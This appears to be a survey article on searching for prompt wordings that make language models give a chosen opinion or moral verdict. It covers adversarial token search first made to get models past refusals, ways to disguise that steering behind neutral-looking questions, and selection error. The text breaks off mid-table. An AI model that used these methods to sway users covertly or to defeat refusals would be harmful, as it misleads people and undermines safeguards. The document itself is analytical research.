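# Automated prompt optimization toward a target opinion or moral conclusion

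## What it means to search for a wording that yields a chosen verdict

People ask large language models contested questions, about immigration or abortion or who was in the wrong in a family quarrel, and often get an answer that takes a side. The side can depend on how the question is worded. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave ten models pairs of political questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Swapping the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for seven open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download, and in 4.2 percent for three closed ones. The share of cases in which a rewording changes the verdict is called the flip rate.

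Automated prompt optimization uses this sensitivity, usually to improve accuracy. For example, a program tries many instructions for sorting bank customers' messages and keeps the one that gets the most messages right. The same program works just as well if "right" means agreeing with an opinion or moral conclusion that someone picked beforehand. That conclusion is the target verdict, and the operator is whoever chooses the wording and wants the verdict, whether a company, a researcher or a user.

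An operator might want to cite the model as an impartial judge, since some users rate a model's moral advice as equal to human counsel or more trustworthy, according to *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026). Others want to shape what people read, and *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models told to argue a conservative or liberal position moved respondents toward that position. A researcher may need the model's labels to support a claim. On some labeling tasks in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), the best prompt beat the average reasonable prompt by five percentage points or more.

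### The task as an optimization problem

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering*, write prompt optimization as a maximization. Among all allowed prompts, find the one with the highest average score on a set of examples, where the score measures how well the model's output matches the correct answer. To get a search for a verdict, put the target verdict where the correct answer stood. For a question $q$, a model $M$ and a target verdict $v$, the operator looks for

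$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in C} \Pr[\,V(M(p,q)) = v\,]$$

Here $M(p,q)$ is the model's reply to question $q$ under wording $p$. The formula uses a probability because the reply can vary from run to run. $V$ maps the reply to a verdict, and $C$ is the set of wordings the operator will accept.

Most of the difficulty is in specifying $C$. Without it, the prompt could simply be "answer yes", and no search would be needed. Li and colleagues describe two common limits, one on the prompt's length and one on how much an edit may change. A search for a verdict also needs a limit on meaning, so that the new wording still asks the original question, but nobody has an exact way to measure whether it does. In *LLM Whisperer*, Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues (2025) allowed only synonym swaps and still had to compile their own dictionaries, because a standard one listed "raw" as a synonym for "newest", which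 would turn "the newest smartphone" into "the raw smartphone".

When a search scores prompts by whether the model gives a chosen verdict rather than the correct answer, a high score is no evidence of whether the verdict is justified. A search for accuracy at least favors prompts that make the model more correct.

### The parts of a search, and what the operator can see

Every search has a source of candidate prompts, a scorer that rates how close each answer comes to the target, a rule for choosing among candidates, and a limit on the number of model calls. The optimizer is the procedure that combines these parts. Candidates can come from a synonym dictionary, from a language model asked to paraphrase, or from token swaps guided by the gradients of the model being prompted (derivatives that indicate which changes to the input should bring the answer closer to the target).

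Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, built a simple prompt optimizer. It starts with the seed prompt "You are a helpful assistant." and uses 16 calls to measure how much scores vary on the task. A second language model then reads the current prompt, along with up to three examples it failed on, and writes two new versions. The optimizer scores each version on the same 10 to 30 examples and keeps it only if it beats the current prompt. The search stops when too few of the 250 budgeted calls remain for another round, and the researchers then score the final prompt on separate test examples. To make the optimizer search for a wording that yields a chosen verdict, an operator would change only the scorer.

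With a fixed number of model calls, testing more wordings means measuring each one less precisely. If a verdict comes out "yes" half the time, the standard error of that estimated rate is 10 percentage points with 25 replies and 5 with 100. In Liu and colleagues' setup, 250 calls allow eleven rounds of rewriting with 10 examples per score, but only four rounds with 25. They compared against methods tested with hundreds to thousands of calls, and anyone with an ordinary paid account could make even that many.

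How fast a search can run depends on the searcher's access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes the usual levels. White-box access includes the model's weights and gradients. Grey-box access is partial and may include, for example, the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. Black-box access is limited to sending text and reading the reply. A search that uses only replies or output probabilities is gradient-free.

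Output probabilities save an enormous amount of work. One of Lin and colleagues' base prompts had 6,144 possible synonym variants. They collected 1,000 replies for each prompt they measured, so testing all the variants that way would have meant over six million replies. Instead they computed one number per variant from the output probabilities:

$$\ell(p) = -\log \Pr[\text{next tokens} \in T \mid p]$$

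$T$ is a set of target words, such as "MacBook" and "Apple" for an operator promoting Apple. The variant with the lowest $\ell$ is the most likely to produce a target word right away. This is a proxy for the operator's goal, since a target word later in the reply would also serve it.

Operators who target commercial models increasingly have to work without token probabilities. According to Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Anthropic's Claude models never returned them and Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which left OpenAI's GPT models as the only one of the three families that still supplied them. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports that requesting them from Astra, a newer OpenAI model, returned an error. Without them, operators have to send the same prompt repeatedly and count the verdicts. They also cannot always switch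 off the variation between runs. This is usually done by setting temperature, the parameter that controls randomness in the choice of tokens, to zero, but Claude Opus 5 rejects temperature settings, as *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) notes. The number of replies an operator has to pay for therefore depends on the model's self-consistency, meaning how often it repeats its verdict on an identical prompt.

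Operators also differ in how much control they have over the model's input. A company that runs a chatbot writes its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Lin and colleagues assume an operator with less control, who can only suggest prompts to users through a prompt library or a rewriting service, and who tests those prompts on the model beforehand.

### Four kinds of target

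The easiest target is a single answer token, where the operator asks for "yes" or "no" and checks the first token. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this case using control theory. For a fixed starting text $x_0$ and a model that always picks its most probable next token, an output $y$ is reachable within $k$ tokens if some added string of at most $k$ tokens makes the model produce $y$. Given a collection of starting texts with a desired output for each, the model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable if the desired output is unreachable within $k$ tokens in at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases. The definition limits the length of the added string but allows it to be gibberish.

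A one-token verdict may also be weak evidence of a stance. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked to state a preference, and they did so between 48.2 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. A forced choice hides these answers. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, had people code a sample of model replies to moral dilemmas and found that agree/disagree scoring exaggerates how much the models' stances shift, partly because it counts abstentions as agreement or disagreement, so a search that uses such a scorer will look more successful than it is.

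Getting a model to mention a name is somewhat more demanding, because the name has to appear in free text, but scoring is still simple. Lin and colleagues counted a reply as a success if any target word appeared in its first 64 tokens. A mention isn't always an endorsement, though, since some of their questions asked for the worst of something, such as the worst polluter among countries.

A stance held through a whole answer is even harder to score. A reply of several paragraphs can open on one side, concede half the case to the other and end by declining to choose. A word list can't capture this, so a person or a second model has to judge which way the text leans. If a model is the judge, the optimizer may find wordings that exploit its quirks and barely change the stance. Longer answers are not always harder to sway, however. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that a politically loaded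 premise in the question had an especially strong effect on free-text answers.

A stance that holds across many questions is the hardest target, because the operator must maximize an average over all of them with one wording, and the model's answers to some may not change. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to direct questions with their answers under four other ways of prompting. No model changed its stance on the oppression of Palestinians or the blockade of Qatar under any of the four. Optimized prompts also tend to fit the material they were optimized on. Liu and colleagues' prompts raised accuracy by 7.1 points on the task they were written for but lowered it by 0.3 points on other tasks. These were ordinary benchmarks, so the results are only limited evidence of how an optimized opinion would carry over to new questions.

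### Telling the model which side to take

Telling a model which stance to take is much simpler than using an optimizer to find a wording that produces it. The system prompts in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), for example, have slots for the topic and the stance, and the researchers fill the stance slot with "in favor of" or "against". But anyone who sees such a prompt can see where the opinion came from, so the operator cannot present it as the model's own view. A neutral-looking wording with the same effect doesn't reveal the source, so the operator can publish the question alongside the answer and invite people to try it.

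In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write realistic political prompts that convey a position without relying on loaded vocabulary alone. The prompts could treat a contested claim as accepted ("why did the reform fail?" would be an example), start from one side's framing, emphasize one side's facts, or appeal to an authority associated with one side. Chalkidis wanted test material for measuring bias, but the exercise also shows that a language model can produce thousands of candidate wordings of this kind.

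There is no sharp distinction between an instruction and a neutral wording. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that their paired terms are not strictly equivalent, since "illegal immigrants" already characterizes the people it names. On a five-point scale, opposed terms moved the average stance by 0.74 points and opposed premises by 1.14, though the second figure partly reflects models agreeing with the premise itself. More slanted wording seems to move the stance further but also make the question look less neutral.

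There is also no clearly neutral wording against which to measure slant. Chalkidis compared prompts built from templates with prompts written by a model and found that they gave systematically different measurements of the same model's politics, most visibly where the framing was supposed to be neutral. An operator accused of using a slanted question can therefore fairly answer that every question is slanted to some degree, but trying two hundred wordings and reporting only one is harder to defend.

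### Selection error and the held-out test

Trying many wordings can also mislead the operator about how well the chosen one works. Suppose eight wordings each yield "yes" half the time, and the operator samples each one 20 times and keeps the one with the most "yes" answers. Each wording's measured rate has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The largest of eight draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen wording will show about 66 percent "yes", although it is no better than the other seven. Any one wording has a 6 percent chance of scoring 14 or more out of 20, but the chance that at least one of the eight does so is 38 percent.

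Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the general formula for a search that scores its candidates on fresh examples. On average the winner's score overstates its true rate by

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K, \qquad \sigma^2 = s^2 + e^2, \qquad h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

where $s$ is the spread of the candidates' true rates, $e$ is the sampling noise and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws (1.42 for eight). In the example $s$ is zero, so the whole 16-point lead is luck. If the eight wordings really did differ, with a spread of 11 points to match the noise, the winner would show roughly 72 percent and truly deliver about 61. The search would have found something, and its own records would make the find look twice as large.

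Testing more wordings makes the problem worse. With a hundred equally good wordings and 20 samples each, the highest-scoring one gives the chosen verdict in about 77 percent of its samples. Taking more samples of each wording helps. With 320 samples for each of the original eight wordings, the highest score is about 54 percent.

A held-out test exposes the error by running the chosen wording again on samples or questions that the search did not use. In the example, 200 fresh replies would come out near 50 percent with a standard error of 3.5 points, which would rule out a true rate of 66 percent. Twenty replies would be too few to tell the two rates apart reliably. If the operator claims that the wording produces a stance across many questions, the test needs new questions too, because new replies to the old questions would still include any advantage the wording has on those particular questions.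 The test also works only once, because an operator who runs it on five finalists and reports the best has added another round to the search.

The inflation is large in practice. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classification and math tasks, keeping each rewrite that scored better, and checked the results against 600 held-out questions. When the search used 16 questions to choose rewrites, its final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. GEPA, a widely used optimizer, showed a gain of 18.8 points on sorting bank customers' messages when it selected on 16 questions, but the real gain was 1.2 points. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes a run in which the optimizer raised its own score from 0.620 to 0.776 while the held-out score fell by 3.22 points.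 These searches aimed at correct answers, but selection inflates the score in the same way when the scorer counts a target verdict.

Hu and Tang found that scoring a search's first and last prompts on 64 unused questions removes the average bias in the reported gain, using only about a tenth of the search's budget. Any single estimate is still off by about 6 points, so confirming an advantage of only a few points takes several hundred unused questions.

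## How far a few added tokens can move a model's output

A search can find a wording that produces a target output only if one exists. In a 2023 control-theory study, Bhargava and colleagues tried to measure how often one does by searching for short strings of tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes) that would make a model output a chosen next token. They didn't test opinions, so their results are only indirect evidence of how often a search for a chosen verdict could succeed.

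### The reachable set

For a model $M$ and a starting text $x_0$, the reachable set contains every output that is reachable within $k$ added tokens:

$$R^k(x_0) = \{\, y : M(u + x_0) = y \ \text{ for some } u \text{ with } |u| \le k \,\}$$

The added string $u$ goes before the starting text, where a system prompt would also go, and $y$ must come immediately after the starting text. If a search finds a string that works, $y$ is in the set, but $y$ may still be in the set if the search finds none, because a better search might succeed.

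Showing that an output is unreachable takes a proof. Bhargava and colleagues have one for self-attention, the operation that lets the tokens in a model's input influence one another. At each position, self-attention produces a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. The starting text pulls this average in some direction, and the added tokens have to cancel any part of the pull that points away from the desired output. The desired output is out of reach if, at any position,

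$$\|Y_\perp\| > k\gamma$$

Here $Y_\perp$ is the part of the starting text's output that is perpendicular to the desired output, and $\gamma$ limits how much each added token can contribute. $\gamma$ depends on how much the layer's weight matrices can stretch a vector, the size of the token vectors, and the starting text. Doubling the number of added tokens doubles the threshold, so longer additions leave fewer outputs out of reach.

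The theorem covers a single attention layer. A full model stacks many such layers with nonlinear steps in between, and Bhargava and colleagues leave the combined effect as an open problem. An operator therefore can't use the theorem to show that a model will never reach a particular verdict. The bound can also be loose, so an output it doesn't exclude may still be unreachable.

### Greedy coordinate gradient search

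For strings of one to three tokens, Bhargava and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary, kept the one that made the target most probable, and then chose the next token to put in front of it in the same way. For strings of four, six, eight and ten tokens they used greedy coordinate gradient search, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to make chat models comply with requests they normally refuse. The search minimizes the negative log probability of the target text:

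$$L(u) = -\log \Pr[\,y \mid u + x_0\,]$$

A target with a 90 percent probability has a loss of about 0.1, and one with a 0.1 percent probability has a loss of about 7. (Lin and colleagues' score for brand names is the same quantity with a set of target words in place of $y$.)

The search starts with random tokens. For each position, the program uses the gradient to estimate how much the loss would change if each other token in the vocabulary were placed there, and shortlists the 128 most promising replacements. It then makes 768 copies of the string, each with the token at one random position replaced by a random token from that position's shortlist. It runs the model on every copy, keeps the one with the lowest loss and repeats the process from there. The trial runs are necessary because the gradient is only accurate for tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large change.

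Bhargava and colleagues ran 34 rounds, or about 26,000 trial strings, for one target at one length. This took about two minutes on one data-center GPU for a 7-billion-parameter model. The method needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't run it directly on a closed commercial model.

### Success rates on Wikipedia text

The models were Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, all trained to continue text and not to chat. The starting texts came from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each target the program tried longer and longer strings and stopped at the first one that worked. With up to ten added tokens, it reached these shares of the targets:

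| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word that actually came next in the article | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely next tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

The first row covers 5,000 texts of 8 to 32 tokens for each smaller model and 500 for Falcon-40b. It is an easy test, since language models learn to predict this word and often rank it near the top without added tokens. The second row is a harder test but uses only 25 texts for the smaller models and 10 for Falcon-40b, each paired with all 75 targets.

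In both tests, the share of unreached targets fell roughly exponentially as the length limit rose, so each extra token removed a similar fraction of the remaining failures. Bhargava and colleagues don't know whether this pattern holds for longer prompts or other kinds of text.

In the third row, over half of the 616 targets were not reached. Among the rest, the number of tokens needed was almost unrelated to how likely the target was at the start. Some of the tokens that Falcon-7b ranked among the least likely became its most likely output after four or fewer added tokens. An operator therefore can't conclude that no prompt would produce an answer just because the model almost never gives it.

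The winner's curse doesn't affect these successes, because a model that always picks its most probable token gives the same output every time. But the program fitted each string to one starting text, and the experiment doesn't show whether any string would work on another text.

### Later optimizers

*Claudini* (2026) lists more than 30 methods descended from greedy coordinate gradient search, some of which need no gradients. It compares optimizers by how well they can use fifteen added tokens to make a model output ten random tokens, on five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the strongest earlier method had an average loss of 4.02 on new targets, or 2.45 after automated tuning. Claude Opus 4.6 assembled an optimizer, mostly from parts of existing ones, that reduced the loss to 0.26. Bhargava and colleagues' success rates are lower bounds found with a much weaker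 optimizer, so their models' reachable sets are probably larger than the table suggests.

GPT-5.5 got an even lower loss, 0.04, by starting the search from a string that already contained the target tokens. The researchers called this a shortcut and left it out of the main comparison. They note that forcing a model to output ten chosen tokens is known to be possible when there is room for fifteen in the prompt, because the prompt can ask the model to repeat them. When the target is an opinion, the equivalent is a prompt that contains the opinion, and only a restriction on what the prompt can mean would rule that out.

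The original search method raises the probability of one fixed reply, even if the model would never phrase it that way. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) replaces this with an objective that scores whole replies the model might plausibly give. This roughly doubled the method's success in getting Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to comply with requests they normally refuse. A search for a verdict would need an objective of this kind, because any wording will do if the reply takes the side the operator wants.

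### From a forced token to a stance

If an operator wants a model to answer "yes" to a contested yes-or-no question, the second row of the table is the closest match, because both "yes" and "no" will usually be among the model's most likely first tokens. That row suggests that some string of ten tokens or fewer would probably produce a "yes", at least on models like those from 2023.

A model writes each token based on the ones before it, so an opening "yes" makes a supporting argument more likely. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) reports the same effect working against the search for adversarial strings. Some strings had a low loss over the whole target text but failed on its first token, and once the model had opened with a refusal, it tended to keep refusing. The loss can be low despite this failure because it is averaged over all the target tokens. If the first of 20 target tokens has a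 probability of 5 percent and the other 19 have 99 percent each, the average loss per token is only 0.16, yet the model will open with something else 95 percent of the time.

However, a reply can start with the target token and still take the other side, as in "Yes, many people believe that, but the evidence is against them." A search that scores only the first token would count this reply as a success. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap between scoring methods for harmful requests. On a very small model, checking replies only for refusal phrases counted 93.3 percent of attempts as successes, but a second model that judged the content accepted 62.6 percent.

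The operator could try to force a whole sentence instead. Bhargava and colleagues left outputs of more than one token to future work, but the number of possible additions limits how many outputs they can force. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, the size they give for Falcon, there are 65,536 possible one-token additions and about 4.3 billion possible two-token outputs. Each addition yields one output, so a single added token can reach at most one in 65,536 of those outputs. In general, a short string can't force most exact texts that are longer than itself. This limit matters less for a stance because a huge number of texts express it, but the operator then again needs a scorer that can recognize the stance in any of them.

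Another obstacle is that the loss doesn't reward readability. Liao and Sun describe the resulting strings as gibberish that rarely occurs in real use. If the operator publishes such a prompt along with the answer, readers will suspect tampering. If the operator can hide the prompt, for example in a chatbot's system prompt, a plain instruction to argue for one side is easier to write and influences the whole answer. Gibberish would be useful mainly against a model that refuses to take sides even when told to, and Bhargava and colleagues didn't test that case.

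### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Wikipedia experiment on current models. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys the links between control theory and language models. Its section on prompting restates the 2023 definitions and the attention bound without new experiments. It lists three weaknesses of prompting: it gives limited control over several tokens, depends on the particular model and can reach only some outputs. Its open questions are largely the ones Bhargava and colleagues raised in 2023, including what happens when a model reasons before it answers. That question matters more now because many current models write out long reasoning first, and an added string has to influence the answer through all of it.

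Researchers can also change a model's behavior by adding a vector to its internal activations, a technique called activation steering. Success at steering is not evidence that a prompt could have the same effect. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove under realistic assumptions that almost surely no prompt produces the same internal states as steering. Their proof doesn't rule out a prompt that leads to the same verdict, since different internal states can produce the same words.

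The closest thing to a test on newer models is *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), though it used ordinary readable prompts and measured a property of whole texts. The researchers asked SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B for stories with a given level of formality between 0 and 1, scored each story with a separate model, and told the model being tested when it had missed the target. Without examples, none of the three could cover the full range within five turns, and all leaned toward formal text. With five examples in the first prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not.

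Control improved with size across Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Without examples, though, the largest still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for levels picked at random. Giving a whole text a chosen property can therefore be difficult even when the prompt openly asks for it. This result may not carry over to stance, since arguing for one side may be easier for a model than writing at a formality of 0.3.

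Cheng and colleagues also define reachability in a way that suits a search with black-box access. They count an output as reachable only if at least a share $p$ of the prompts in some chosen collection produce it. If there are $N$ possible outputs, a random sample of

$$m \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}$$

prompts (and at least $N$) will turn up all the reachable ones with probability at least $1-\delta$. Take three possible verdicts, "yes", "no" and undecided. With 80 random prompts, an operator has at least a 95 percent chance of seeing every verdict that 5 percent or more of the prompts produce. For verdicts that only 1 percent produce, it takes 408. The guarantee applies only to the collection the operator samples from, and a random sample of readable questions would almost never include the kind of string that greedy coordinate gradient search finds.

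## Searches that aimed at a moral profile or a political perspective

An operator usually wants to do more than force a model's first word. They may want the model to weigh moral considerations in a particular way or write from a particular political side. Researchers have run several searches for prompts that produce a target moral profile, political perspective, set of national values or personality trait. One team searched by hand, and in most of the automated searches the prompt could name the target, so the target was something close to a stance. No team looked for a neutral-sounding question that yields a verdict chosen in advance.

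### Choosing from a list of short prompts

Moral foundations theory sorts moral intuitions into five kinds, called foundations, which concern harm, fairness, loyalty to one's own group ("ingroup"), authority and purity. Psychologists measure how much weight a person gives each foundation with a questionnaire of 30 scored items. For half of the items, people rate how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, is to right and wrong. For the other half, they rate how much they agree with statements such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn." Each answer is a number from 0 to 5, and the score for a foundation is the average of its six answers.

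Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave this questionnaire to several models. They then looked for short prompts that would make DaVinci2, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, weight one foundation as heavily as possible relative to the others. They tried at least 26 one-sentence prompts and kept the best one for each foundation. Because the questionnaire came with a rated sample sentence that could influence the model's own ratings, they picked the sample rating at random, asked each question 50 times and used the most common answer.

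*General Social Agents* (2025) calls this kind of search, in which every candidate comes from a finite library, the selection method. It also describes an alternative, in which an optimizer adjusts numbers in a prompt template, such as the strength of a trait. Selection can only find prompts that are already in the library. Abdulhai and colleagues, for example, found no prompt that raised the fairness score without also raising the harm score. But selection can still produce results its author didn't expect. They list "You believe some people are more important than others" among their authority prompts, yet it produced the highest score for purity.

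They also tested whether the winning prompts changed the model's behavior on another task. They put each prompt before a conversation in which a fundraiser for the charity Save the Children offered a choice of five donation amounts from $10 to $250. They ran each conversation 20 times and did the same with three political labels and with no prompt.

| Target | Prompt | Average donation and spread |
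|---|---|---|
| Harm | You do not like to cause harm. | $88.09 ± 34.64 |
| Fairness | You believe the rich and poor should be treated with equity. | $108.07 ± 17.15 |
| Authority | You believe in traditional roles. | $97.71 ± 35.91 |
| Purity | You believe that some people are more important than others. | $112.45 ± 14.91 |
| Ingroup | You would sacrifice yourself for your country. | $144.87 ± 6.35 |
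| None | No prompt | $92.66 ± 15.17 |
| Conservative | You are politically conservative. | $23.93 ± 50.81 |
| Moderate | You are politically moderate. | $79.36 ± 10.43 |
| Liberal | You are politically liberal. | $95.86 ± 7.61 |

The model gave 39 percent less under the harm prompt than under the ingroup prompt, mostly because donations rose under the ingroup prompt. If the spreads are standard deviations over the 20 runs, the harm and authority averages differ from the no-prompt average by only about half a standard error, so those two prompts may have had no effect on donations. The ingroup result is much too large to be noise. It could reflect a change in the model's moral profile, but the winning sentence also mentions sacrifice, and that word alone could make a model more generous without changing its profile. Testing several differently worded prompts with equally high ingroup scores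 would distinguish between these explanations.

A plain political label moved donations further than any of the selected prompts, but it didn't reliably produce the profile it named. Abdulhai and colleagues added up the differences between the model's five scores and the average scores of conservatives in an online sample. The total rose from 1.23 with no prompt to 2.44 with "You are politically conservative", because the label made the model put less weight on fairness than real conservatives do. They suggest that GPT-3 had learned a caricature of conservatism. An operator who only named the target would have moved the model away from it. Scoring prompts by their distance from the human profile would have revealed this.

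The ingroup prompt raised donations and the conservative label cut them, even though people who put a strong emphasis on ingroup and authority tend to be conservative. An operator therefore can't assume that a prompt for a moral profile will also produce the matching politics. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) describes the connection between moral profiles and politics in language models as not yet systematically studied.

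DaVinci2 was also easy to influence. Political labels brought its scores closer to those of liberals and moderates, but they didn't work as well on Google's PaLM or on DaVinci3, a later GPT-3 version that OpenAI is believed to have trained on human feedback. DaVinci3's ratings on five of the first ten questions never varied. Abdulhai and colleagues note that models trained this way answer the questionnaire so confidently that it becomes a less sensitive measure.

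### A scorer trained on opinion pieces

Kim, Mau and Vesey (2025), in *Perspective Dial*, used text embeddings to build a scorer that can rate essays, which a questionnaire can't do. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar content get similar lists. Ordinary embeddings of two articles about the same election are similar even if the articles support opposite candidates, so Kim and colleagues retrained theirs to separate the sides.

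They collected opinion pieces about the 2024 US presidential election and sorted them into left-leaning, right-leaning and center based on their own reading. They then trained a network on pairs of these texts. The same network embedded both texts in a pair, and training adjusted it until the similarity of the two embeddings came close to a target value. The target was 1 for two texts from the same group, 0 for a left-leaning and a right-leaning text, and 0.35 for a center text paired with either side. They trained a second scorer on posts by fans of the soccer clubs Real Madrid and Barcelona and by neutral fans.

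Each embedding has 768 numbers. To let a user choose a target, Kim and colleagues compressed them to two with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the texts vary most. The user picks a point on the resulting map, and the loss is the distance from that point to the text the model writes:

$$L(p) = \lVert z(M(p)) - z^* \rVert_2$$

Here $M(p)$ is the model's text under prompt $p$, $z$ converts a text to its position on the map, and $z^*$ is the chosen point. An operator could in principle ask for a position slightly left of center, which is hard to specify with a yes-or-no verdict.

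Kim and colleagues describe swapping tokens one at a time, as in greedy coordinate gradient search, but their experiments used whole phrases. They combined a base phrase with additional phrases, sent every combination to GPT-4 and kept the one whose output was closest to the target. For both topics and all three perspectives, the search returned the correct phrase.

The search succeeded at an easy task, because the base phrases already specified the perspective. One instructed GPT-4 to write as someone who leans left, another as someone who leans right, and a third asked for neutral text. The search only had to find the instruction that matched the target, which a person could do by reading the three phrases. A harder test would keep the neutral base phrase throughout and measure how far the additional phrases alone could shift the text's perspective.

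The political scorer was also unreliable. Left-leaning texts held out of training had an average similarity of 0.53 to the left-leaning training texts and 0.62 to the right-leaning ones. Before training, the figures were 0.45 and 0.43, so training turned a slightly correct result into a wrong one. The scorer placed right-leaning texts correctly, at 0.67 to their own side and 0.44 to the other, and the soccer scorer separated the two clubs easily. Since the political scorer separated the texts it was trained on, it had probably learned features of those particular articles. Kim and colleagues suggest training on more texts that cover each perspective more fully.

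An optimizer using this scorer to find left-leaning text could select text that readers would call right-leaning. A held-out test with the same scorer wouldn't reveal the problem, because the scorer would make the same errors on the new answers. The operator would need human readers or a scorer trained on different texts to detect it.

### Optimizers that write their own candidates

People wrote the candidate prompts in both of these experiments. Newer optimizers use a language model to write them, so the search can include prompts the operator didn't think of.

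MIPROv2 is an optimizer in DSPy, a programming framework that treats prompts as settings to tune. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps. It first collects sets of worked examples that could go into the prompt. A proposer model then writes varied instructions, some of which might stress the answer format while others ask for reasoning. MIPROv2 searches for the best combination of instruction and examples using Bayesian optimization, which predicts from the scores so far which untested combination is most promising, tests it on a small batch and updates the prediction. Operators can also leave out the examples and search over instructions alone. DSPy includes a more conservative optimizer, COPRO, that repeatedly rewrites the current best instruction and keeps the highest-scoring version.

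Like Liu and colleagues' simple optimizer, the one in *GEPA* (2025) has a second model rewrite a prompt after reading how it did on a few examples, but it also gives that model written comments on what went wrong. For a stance, a comment such as "the last paragraph concedes the main point" could give the second model something specific to fix. If the new prompt scores better, the optimizer tests it on a larger validation set.

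GEPA also keeps any prompt that does best on at least one validation example, even if its average score is mediocre, and chooses the next prompt to rewrite from this group. This could help an operator who wants one wording to work across many questions, because a prompt that only shifts answers about immigration remains available for later rewrites. Nobody appears to have published a test of GEPA with a stance or a moral profile as the target.

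### Value profiles as targets

Such tests of MIPROv2 have had mixed results. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) wanted models to give advice that matched the models' stated values. They used ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including security, tradition, achievement and benevolence. For each of several thousand personal dilemmas, the model first stated whether advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each value, then wrote the advice in a separate step. Two other models labeled which values the advice favored or opposed.

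The score was the macro-F1 between the stated and the judged values. For a label such as "encourage", F1 combines the share of judged labels that were right with the share of true labels that the judge's output recovered. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over the three labels. Random labels score about 0.30 on these dilemmas, and a perfect match scores 1.

Rakshit and colleagues ran MIPROv2 with GPT-4o-mini as both the proposer and the model under test. They limited the search to 10 candidate instructions and 12 trials with four dilemmas each. They optimized on 25 dilemmas and compared the prompts on another 25. When the model wrote advice directly, their own prompt scored 0.427 and the optimized prompt scored 0.385. When it reasoned explicitly first, the scores were 0.3759 and 0.3762, respectively. They used their original prompts for the rest of the study.

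The drop of 0.042 over 25 test dilemmas is weak evidence that optimization did harm. The scores for advice after reasoning had standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.10 across dilemmas. If the direct advice varied as much, the drop is less than twice its standard error. The search used even less data, averaging scores over only four dilemmas, which gives a standard error of 0.04 to 0.05. That is as large as the difference between the two prompts, so the optimizer would often have selected the worse of two candidates.

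The target was also unusual because it came from the model's own statements and changed from dilemma to dilemma, so a single instruction couldn't describe it. A fixed profile, such as "always favor tradition", would probably be easier. Another experiment in the study supports this. Rakshit and colleagues had a group of models compare each finished answer with the stated values and rewrite it to fit them better. Two rounds of rewriting raised GPT-4o's score from 0.451 to 0.577. The same judging system guided the rewriting and computed the score, but human raters who didn't know which version was which also preferred the rewritten answers in about two thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties. A chatbot company could use this method instead of an optimized prompt, but it couldn't then publish a question that reproduces the answer elsewhere.

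Eren and colleagues had more success with MIPROv2. They tried to match the average values of people in a given country, as measured by ten questions from international surveys on topics such as happiness, trust, national pride and respect for authority. A standard formula converts the answers into a position on a map with two axes, one running from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. The score was the distance between the model's position and the country's, so no judge had to interpret free text.

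The researchers split the countries into five groups. They optimized an instruction on four groups and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested on every group. They compared the results with those from a hand-written instruction, "You are a citizen of X." The table gives the average distances, where smaller is better.

| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B |
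|---|---|---|---|---|---|
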